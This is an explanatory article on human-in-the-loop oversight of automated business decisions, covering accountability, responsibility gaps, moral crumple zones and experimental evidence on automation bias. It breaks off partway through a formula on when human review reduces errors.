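# Human-in-the-loop requirements and accountability for automated decisions in companies

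## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before a decision takes effect. Legislators, professional bodies and companies often require one. Software may then score a loan application, rank job candidates or pick a factory to close, but a person has to make the decision or sign it off. Such software is called an automated decision system. The term covers anything that produces a decision, or a recommendation that people normally follow, whether it uses machine learning or is just a spreadsheet with a cut-off score.

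Defenders of human-in-the-loop requirements usually expect a person to catch the machine's mistakes and want somebody to answer for the result. A requirement can achieve the second aim without the first, since a person may have to answer for errors they had no real chance of catching.

### The IBM maxim

A famous slogan, usually traced to a 1979 IBM training manual, expresses the wish for someone who will answer for a decision: "A computer can never be held accountable. Therefore a computer must never make a ..."

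The evidence for that origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that a Twitter user first posted a photograph of the page in February 2017. The same user later said that it came from internal training in 1979, and wrote in 2021 that a flood had destroyed the original two years earlier. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times for another enquirer, Jonty Wareing, and found nothing. That is weak evidence against the page, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), an article on IBM's website, opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The evidence is therefore a photograph and the word of the person who posted it, and neither shows that the line was ever IBM policy.

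The page's argument has a gap. It goes from the premise that people can't hold a computer accountable to the conclusion that they must not let one make a management decision. That step requires the assumption that only a decision-maker whom others can hold accountable may make a management decision. It is easier to believe the weaker assumption that somebody must be accountable for every management decision. An executive who lets a program decide which shops to close could be that person, just as she is when she delegates the decision to a subordinate. If we accept only the weaker assumption, the premise can be true and the conclusion false.

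Some critics dispute the premise that computers cannot be held accountable. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, points out that engineers can watch a computer continuously, rewire it when it misbehaves and replace every copy at once, all of which would be monstrous if done to an employee. He thinks people who accept the premise mean that nobody can socially punish a computer, but he sees social punishment as only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Stahl, in *Responsible computers?*, treats responsibility as something people ascribe to one another, and argues that they could ascribe a "quasi-responsibility" to computers without first settling whether computers are persons or agents.

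Masley is right about correction, but accountability is different. Within a company, it means having a duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and bearing consequences if the explanation fails. As far as anyone can tell, a program loses nothing when it is retrained. Its explanations aren't worth much either. One reader replied to Masley that an AI system asked to account for an action would produce a plausible story with no connection to its actual computation. Masley's own examples also involve a company. When a driverless Waymo taxi runs over a cat, everyone can see from the brand on the car whom to complain to, and the firm has money to lose. The premise that a machine can't be held accountable still holds, but the conclusion that it shouldn't make decisions is weaker, because a machine might be an acceptable decider as long as an identifiable firm or person stands behind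 it. Bonderud, writing for IBM, doesn't insist on that conclusion either, and answers "Maybe" when asking whether AI should be used for management decisions.

### In, on and over the loop

Suppose a retailer with three hundred shops uses a system that analyzes sales, rents and visitor numbers each month and recommends one shop to close. The company could give its regional manager any of three jobs.

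Suppose a manager oversees a system that recommends which of a company's shops to close. If she is *in* the loop, she receives each recommendation, and the shop stays open until she approves its closure. If she is *on* the loop, the system automatically sends notice to the landlord after ten days unless she stops it. If she is *over* the loop, she never sees recommendations for particular shops. She sets the policy (close a shop after six loss-making quarters, never more than five shops a year, never the last one in a town) and reviews the overall results twice a year.

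These arrangements differ in what happens while the manager is off sick. If she is in the loop, no shop closes. If she is on the loop, the shop closes because nobody stops it. If she is over the loop, shops keep closing under the rules she last set. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the whole vocabulary, lists the same point among the things a designer has to settle, namely whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it or needs a positive instruction.

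One company can use several arrangements at once. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance for businesses from Singapore's data protection commission, describes Suade Labs, whose software prepares banks' regulatory reports. Suade keeps a human in the loop to interpret the results, because this takes expert knowledge and mistakes are expensive. For tuning the model, where clients differ on whether they prefer false alarms or missed cases, people only adjust the settings. A company can also decide when to require approval by the amount of money involved. A commentator at Singapore Law Watch would let an AI assistant spend $20 on stationery without asking, but would want it to ask before spending $20,000. He thinks asking every time would not work, because a person with hundreds of requests a day ends up clicking "approve" without thinking.

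Organisations and researchers use these terms differently. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as one arrangement, in which a person monitors the system and can take over. It adds "out of the loop" for systems that no person can override, and gives the example of the ride-hailing company Grab, whose software allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. Yet Grab's staff keep reviewing how the model performs, which in the shop example would put them over the loop. The European Commission's page for the 2019 ethics guidelines on trustworthy AI has "human-in-command" as its third term. Cowen and Williams (2021), writing for a military readership in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the person on the loop control over planning only, and the person in the loop complete control to start or stop the automation. By their usage, the manager who writes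 the closure policy is on the loop. Readers of a company's policy therefore need to check what the person can do, and when, rather than rely on the term.

### What a "final decision" contains

Policies often promise that a person makes the final decision, but "final decision" covers four powers: proposing a course of action, approving it, vetoing it, and answering for the result. These need to be kept separate, much as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) insists on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution.

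People overlook the power to propose alternatives. Suppose a manager can accept or refuse a shop closure that the system proposes, but can't put forward another shop or suggest asking the landlord for a lower rent. The system then determines what she gets to decide about. Over a few years of honest and careful review, she might refuse a tenth of the closures and still end up with a chain whose shape she never chose.

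A single approver can both approve and veto a decision, but these powers separate when there are several approvers. If the signature of any one of three directors is enough to close a shop, each can approve the closure but none can veto it, because a refusal only sends the file to the next director. The manager on the loop can stop a closure, but it doesn't need her consent and goes ahead if she says nothing.

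A person also needs time to use a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to an army publication, a human operator certifies the target. The military writer Peter W. Singer, whom the report quotes, thinks that in practice the operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if that person's supervision is too limited to matter.

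A person may have to answer for the result without having any of the other three. The manager of the closed shop has to answer to the staff and the local paper for a decision that she received by email. The situation is more awkward when someone who holds a veto has to answer for the whole result. Bonderud recounts an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. The person behind the wheel, whose job was to supervise the car as it drove, admitted to having looked at a phone and was arrested on charges of vehicular homicide.

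### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "answering for the result" to mean three things that follow different rules. *Moral responsibility* means someone can appropriately be blamed or praised for an outcome. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and to bear consequences if the explanation fails. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay, to repair or to undergo punishment.

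Suppose the retailer's system recommends closing a shop whose sales have been falling for a year. Roadworks outside caused the drop and will finish by spring, but the system has no data on roadworks. The manager approves the closure, and forty people lose their jobs. The landlord then produces a lease that requires the retailer to keep trading there for another four years.

Whether the manager is morally responsible depends on what she knew, what she could have found out, and whether she was free to refuse. She deserves blame if she drove past the roadworks every morning and signed anyway, but much less if she works two hundred miles away and had ten minutes to read the file.

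Accountability comes with the job. The operations director may never have heard of the shop, but the board is entitled to ask him why it closed, and he may lose his bonus or his job if he can only cite the system's score. He can owe the board that explanation even if he is not to blame. But somebody has to have given him that duty, and introducing a machine tends to make it unclear who that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* opens by noting that new technology changes the roles in a workplace, and that the people in them need to learn what their new roles require. Spreading the duty among many people is a poor substitute for assigning it to a particular person. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

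The company is liable to the landlord for breaking the lease, even if everyone involved acted sensibly. Conversely, a manager who approves a closure to spite a colleague deserves blame but may have broken no law. A company can also pay compensation instead of explaining its decision. The retailer could settle with the landlord in a week, and the forty employees might never learn why their shop was on the list.

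The IBM maxim about accountability leaves open who is to blame and who pays. A company can satisfy it on paper by writing a name next to each decision, even if nobody was in a position to decide well.

### Where the phrase came from

Engineers originally used "loop" literally. Wilson and colleagues reproduce an early diagram from research on teleoperation, the control of machines from a distance, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the motor changes what the sensor picks up. An operator who watches and sends commands back becomes part of this circuit, and is therefore a human in the loop. In aviation, the emphasis moved towards information. Researchers worried that automation would fly the aircraft so smoothly that pilots would lose track of what it was doing and fall "out of the loop". The phrase is also used in flight simulation. According to IEEE's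 *Human In The Loop*, an overview from the engineers' association, simulators have had a human in the loop since the 1960s, to train pilots for emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air.

In weapons policy, the question became who decides to fire. Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input. Terms were inconsistent even in this field. The US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes weapons that a human supervises, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the department's policy.

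In machine learning, "human in the loop" has a meaning that does not involve decision-making. Lasky's reference entry *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)* (2025) defines it as using human intelligence alongside machine intelligence to make machine learning efficient and effective. People in this loop label examples or correct outputs so that the model improves. Wilson and colleagues accept that such training is a genuine loop, but add that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

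Present-day definitions often cover all of this. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* requires only that people be involved "at some point in the AI workflow". The retailer could meet that standard by paying two analysts to mark last year's closures as good or bad, so that the system learns from them, or by having shop staff type in the daily visitor numbers. It could then tell the press, truthfully by that definition, that its closure system has a human in the loop, even though nobody approves any of the closures. The claim sounds more plausible because, in everyday English, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping her informed.

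Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They also see a legal motive for it, since some European data protection rights apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone. Their argument is about language, and they have not counted how many organisations do it. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" actually do. They also want writers to use the metaphor far less, because a decision system lacks the feedback path that a robot has. That seems a little strict, since closing one shop does change the figures for its neighbours, though no manager steers by those figures as a pilot steers by instruments. Whether or not the metaphor fits, their practical advice is useful. They suggest asking whether the person takes part while the system is learning or while it is deciding and, if it is deciding, what effect the person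 has. At the retailer, that means finding the point, if there is one, at which a closure cannot go ahead until someone answers.

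## Who is responsible when a person approves what a machine decided?

The regional manager who approved closing the shop beside the roadworks seems responsible for the closure, because she could have refused. Some philosophers nevertheless think that when people act on the output of a learning machine, there may be nobody who is responsible for the result, not even the person who approved it. They call this a *responsibility gap*, meaning that someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

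### The argument for a gap

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do, and anyone who uses the device as described accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer, because candles aren't supposed to explode. In both cases, people hold responsible whoever had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives based on them.

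Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this division. Matthias gives the example of an office lift that adapts to traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings after installation. More testing would not have removed the problem either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias regards these errors as a feature of such machines.

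The full argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of it and enough control over it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system lack that knowledge and control for some of its particular outputs.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those outputs.

Matthias defends the claims about knowledge and control, but he doesn't argue that the machine is not a moral agent. Sparrow (2007) does, in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would be tried for war crimes, but it is hard to say whom a court should try when the aircraft made the choice. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and once it learns from experience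 it will make choices they never foresaw. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into action but didn't pick the target. He would have to answer for a stray artillery shell, but Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible in the same way. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent.

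Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. They act on their own, so their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are too young to be blamed.

He also adds a moral premise that Matthias doesn't use, which is that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, because armies owe their enemies at least that. If nobody can be, using the weapon is wrong. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and its laws instead.

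Neither Matthias nor Sparrow thought that putting a human in the loop would solve the problem. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if such an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on a computer that marks the objects around him as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, the fact that the pilot made the final decision doesn't settle who is responsible.

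Matthias's point about experts doesn't fit most companies well. A retailer usually buys a closure system to save its property analysts time, and those analysts could still check the few closures that matter most. Sparrow's pilot is a harder case, and the regional manager is in much the same position. Her veto gives her control over whether the shop closes but no knowledge of whether the score is right, and according to the argument, she needs both to be responsible.

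### Looking further back than the output

Most critics of the argument focus on the decision to use the system rather than on any particular output. Imagine that one in twenty of the closures recommended in the retailer's trials was a mistake. If the directors then close sixty shops, they should expect about three wrong closures, though they can't say which three. Matthias sets such statistics aside because they don't guarantee that the machine is right in any one case. That is true, but it doesn't answer a charge of recklessness, because a person can be reckless without knowing whom he will harm, as when he fires a gun into a crowd.

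Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about a car company's managers. If the managers put a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough, they are to blame for what it does there. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that commanders can have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm.

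Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. Either nobody is to blame for a harm, or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are indirectly to blame. Suppose the directors tested the system carefully and it made fewer mistakes than the committee it replaced, but it still closed a good shop. Matthias would see a responsibility gap here, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would see bad luck. Matthias's own paper gives their view some support. He accepts that when a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. It isn't obvious why the lift case is different, except that lifts will be far more common.

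The premise that responsibility requires knowledge can also be disputed, because people are often to blame for what they didn't know if they should have found out. The question then becomes how much care is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for learning machines if their makers keep failures as low as the technology allows.

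Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this restates the problem, since nobody has settled what reasonable care for such machines is. They also worry that engineers would set their own standard. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion, because it can be biased or too conservative. Their reply seems right about new systems, but it gets weaker the longer a system is in use. A company that has used the same closure system for five years has a record of its errors and can't easily claim that nobody knew what to check.

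Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. One proposal for autonomous weapons is that a person of high standing should agree, as a condition of office, to answer for whatever the machines do, even when nothing else connects her to a particular act. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, uses rank differently, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Companies already do something like accepting responsibility in advance when a chief executive resigns over a scandal she knew nothing about. This works well for accountability and liability, because people can agree to take on a duty to explain or to pay. It works less well for blame, because promising to resign if the recruitment software discriminates can't make a chief executive guilty of discrimination.

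The remaining premise is that the machine isn't a moral agent. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technological entities as well as people. People do get angry with machines, and engineers correct them. But anger at a scoring system won't get the forty employees of the closed shop an explanation or any money unless it leads them to a person or a firm.

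### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these gaps have to be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this position makes no sense, because nobody can seriously recognise a gap in responsibility and be indifferent to it, just as there can be no calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may well be right about what the term “responsibility gap” implies, but Königs could drop the term and still ask whether it is a problem when nobody is to blame for a harm.

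Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give some reasons why gaps in responsibility matter. People who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and angry people may blame a scapegoat if they have no proper target. A company can compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault, but the loss of care is harder to fix. If "the system recommended it" always excuses the regional manager, she has little reason to ring the shop and ask why sales have dropped.

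Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, no option does justice to every serious moral consideration, so whoever chooses has to live with having failed somebody. Handing such choices to a machine could spare people that burden, as long as they accept that nobody is then responsible in the usual way. For example, if a manufacturer has enough orders for only one of two equally good factories in equally dependent towns, a director who picks between them may think about the other town for years.

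Danaher's argument is good when there really is no reason left to prefer one option over another, but then a coin toss would work just as well, and nobody would mistake it for analysis. The argument doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. The decision about the shop beside the roadworks had a right answer that someone could have found, so it was not a tragic choice.

*Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, suggests that much of this dispute repeats an older one about "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for what they do. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, the forty employees need a person to resent, and there may not be one. But better testing and a large fine might be enough if the purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the next bad closure.

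### Four gaps in place of one

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this *culpability* and think Matthias's argument concerns only this kind of responsibility. They describe three other kinds that automation can weaken.

A *culpability gap* occurs when people cause avoidable harm but each has a legitimate excuse. For example, a supermarket's pricing system might triple the price of bottled water in a town whose mains supply has just failed. The supplier designed the software for ordinary demand and told its customers so. The pricing team tested it on two years of ordinary weeks. The duty manager, who has an hour each morning to approve four hundred price changes, approved this one. A phone call would have prevented the harm, but it's hard to say who should have made it.

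*Moral accountability* is the everyday expectation that people can say why they did something, whether or not anyone is accusing them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a computer's diagnosis to her patient. In a company, a deputy who missed a promotion might ask her department head why. The head approved the computer's ranking but knows only that the deputy came eleventh. Even if the ranking was fair, the deputy still doesn't know what to do differently next year.

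Politicians, officials and others with a public function also have a duty of *public accountability*. They must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, which can question them, judge them and impose consequences. This duty also concerns companies that do public work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who supplied American states with software for allocating welfare benefits and could not or would not explain its mistakes. Such systems also move discretion from the caseworkers who meet claimants to programmers and data analysts whom claimants never see. A private firm is accountable to its board and its regulators in a similar way.

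*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals. People can fall short of it because they don't see the duty or because they lack the ability or will to carry it out. The head of a firm that sells tenant-screening software may believe that her job is to speed up lettings and that wrongful refusals are the landlords' responsibility. One of her testers may recognize the duty but have a launch date to meet and no data on the tenants the software rejected.

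Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies can create responsibility gaps without machine learning. Even a spreadsheet can create one if the person who chose its cut-off score left years ago. They also warn that a remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. A fund that compensates victims without asking who was at fault pays people promptly, but it also reduces the pressure to find out who was careless.

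### Signing what one cannot assess

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose *meaningful human control* as a remedy, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They use a 2018 account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which control requires more than a person who can press a button. The first condition, *tracking*, requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, *tracing*, requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use knows enough about what it can and can't do. That person must also be aware that others may fairly hold her to account for the system's behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role.

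Suppose a system recommends that a medical wholesaler close its northern warehouse. The operations director can't follow the model behind the recommendation, but the savings look good, so she signs. She doesn't know that two rural hospitals depend on that warehouse for same-day deliveries.

One way to check for tracking is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes. Without the hospitals, the model would have produced the same recommendation and the director would have signed the same form, so the arrangement fails to track a reason that surely counts. Her inability to follow the model doesn't cause this failure. If the warehouse manager had to list urgent customers before any closure, and the list could stop the closure, the arrangement would track the hospitals even though the director understood the model no better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow for this when they say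 that the human parts of a system can respond to the reasons.

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. The same arrangement might follow the finance director's wishes exactly and take no account of the warehouse workers.

Tracing fails for another reason. It requires one person to meet all of its conditions, but here they are split between two people. The director knows that she will have to answer for the closure, and she is free to refuse it, but she doesn't know that the model leaves out delivery times. An analyst at the software supplier knows this, but he has never heard of the warehouse and doesn't consider himself answerable for it.

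The director wouldn't need to learn the mathematics to be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that explaining how an algorithm works is neither sufficient nor always necessary for responsibility. Specialists may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour only long afterwards, too late to help the person who has to sign today. But someone who knows that a system is opaque and understands its limitations can be responsible for choosing to rely on it. If the analyst had told the director in one sentence that the model ignores delivery times, and she had signed without asking who needed fast deliveries, she would deserve the blame.

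The account doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their use of it as a sketch for others to develop. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more definite procedure for software designers. It defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people have on paper and the control they actually have. Designers compare how the system behaves with what each person around it is supposed to do, look for mismatches, and write a requirement for human oversight to address each one. In a user study, experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. However, most participants were students, and the method has not yet been tested on a real industrial project.

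### The nearest person and the many hands

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, employed by Uber to watch the car and take over if necessary. Federal safety investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, its supervision of operators like her, and Arizona's oversight of such tests.

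Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, writing before the plea, object to the narrow idea of control behind the case against her. The car would have responded if she had intervened, so the law treated her as the one in control. But Uber had chosen to use public roads to test features that were not yet safe, and Arizona's authorities had made the tests possible to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the authorities both bear some of the moral blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the family and the public an explanation.

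The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls positions like Vasquez's *moral crumple zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an accident absorbs the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez fits the description imperfectly, because her job was to watch the road, she wasn't watching it, and she could have braked. But a person can be at fault and still take more than her share of the blame. Vasquez had neither decided to test the car on public roads nor built the sensing system that failed, yet she was the only one who faced criminal charges.

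In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*: when many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to identify any one of them as responsible. Automated driving also involves many parties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list a driver, a carmaker, a company that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

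With many hands, blame spreads so thinly that nobody seems to deserve any, whereas in a crumple zone one person gets nearly all of it. The two often occur together, because when nobody can work out how to divide the blame among eight parties, the driver is still easy to find. A manager who signs an approval form is even easier to find, because the form has their name and the date on it, while the names of the people who decided what data to leave out may not be written down anywhere.

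### What the signature settles

The regional manager's signature gives the retailer's board someone to question and a regulator someone to write to. This closes part of the accountability gap, which is useful because the board might otherwise spend weeks finding out which team was in charge of the model. Requiring her approval can also make her culpable if she knows enough to refuse but signs anyway.

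A person who approves a system's decision leaves the moral accountability gap open unless somebody has equipped her to explain the recommendation. An employee who asks why the shop closed will learn only that she approved it. Her approval doesn't strengthen active responsibility among the people who built and bought the system, and may make them less careful if they count on her to catch what they miss. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that overseers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they create a false sense of legitimacy. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens. They also describe "moral outsourcing", in which people shift ethical responsibility on to the machine. If a firm has a human approver, it can shift that responsibility on to her as well.

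The culpability gap is the one an approver is most likely to hide. In the bottled water case, an inquiry with no duty manager to question would have found that the supplier and the pricing team had good excuses, and the supermarket would have had to admit that nobody was watching for emergencies. Because her initials are beside the new price, the inquiry can blame her and look no further. She had an hour to approve four hundred price changes, or nine seconds each. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether a careful person would have noticed a problem in that time.

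## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Psychologists have studied this by giving people an automated aid, making it fail at chosen moments and counting how often they notice. People, including experts, miss many of the failures. They also overrule the machine when it is right. In a company whose system rarely errs, wrongly overruling it can cause more mistakes than careful review prevents.

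### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't report it. In a *commission error*, she follows the system's recommendation even though other information in front of her contradicts it. A payments clerk who works with a fraud filter makes an omission error if she pays a forged invoice because the filter didn't flag it. She makes a commission error if she blocks a genuine supplier that the filter flagged, even though the supplier's matching contract and bank details are open on her screen.

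*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a computer that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was reliable but not infallible.

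According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, each student faced 100 events. The computer gave no warning of six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account in Aviation Today, reports that students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the computer's instruction was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

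In Skitka's report, students with the computer responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and those without it to 83.7. The published abstract says that the students without the computer outperformed the others, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the computer failed. Students with the computer gave about six fewer correct responses on those events and about eleven more on the 88 it handled properly. A company that bought such an aid would make fewer errors overall, but some of them would be errors that its staff hardly ever made before.

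The students estimated that about 82% of the computer's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was perfect doesn't explain why they followed it. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight that Aviation Today also describes. When a false engine fire warning appeared on the display, virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

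Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether pilots check automation more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this pattern appeared only in a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing signs that had not been there. An approver who has to explain a bad decision to the board might likewise sincerely describe evidence that she never saw.

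### Doctors, recruiters and bankers

In a randomised crossover study, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI. This percentage doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians worse, because it leaves out the errors they made without it. A clinician who made twenty errors alone and eleven with the AI, five of them copied from it, would match that figure and still have done better with the AI.

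Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

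The experiment used no real AI system, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of scans. The figures show how strongly a bad suggestion can influence an expert, but not how often this happens in practice. They are consistent with older research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that both novices and experts become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. Most managers have such competing tasks.

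The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to ordinary company decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 528 people in Italy and Germany first played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to test how well they would work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to build systems that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version left out both.

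In one experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made twelve choices between two applicants. Some worked alone, some used a generic system, and others used one designed to be fair. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both systems equally often, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic one from causing discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

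In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues say that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. Each choice was between two people, so a coin toss would have agreed with the system about half the time, and participants do not seem to have followed it blindly. An earlier account from the Commission, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), says that the overseers largely ignored the advice. The generic system still made their choices more discriminatory, and some participants overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Before they saw any applicants, 60% had said they preferred Germans.

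Pay may also have influenced participants' choices, because the researchers paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and the generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) notes that in later interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers are unlikely to correct an output that they have a reason to want or don't regard as a mistake.

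### When review adds errors

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. It does little harm when the machine is often wrong, but when nearly all of the machine's recommendations are right, it can lead reviewers to overrule many good ones.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones, which is respectable compared with the experiments above, but also overturns 3% of the right ones.

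| Recommendations | She lets them stand | She overturns them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong | 10 stay wrong | 10 become right |
| 980 right | about 951 stay right | about 29 become wrong |

About 39 decisions are now wrong, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed them. Even if the reviewer had caught all 20 original errors, the 29 new ones she introduced would remain.

To find out when review helps, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that she overturns. The error rate is *e* before the review. After it, the error rate is

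*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, which can also be written as

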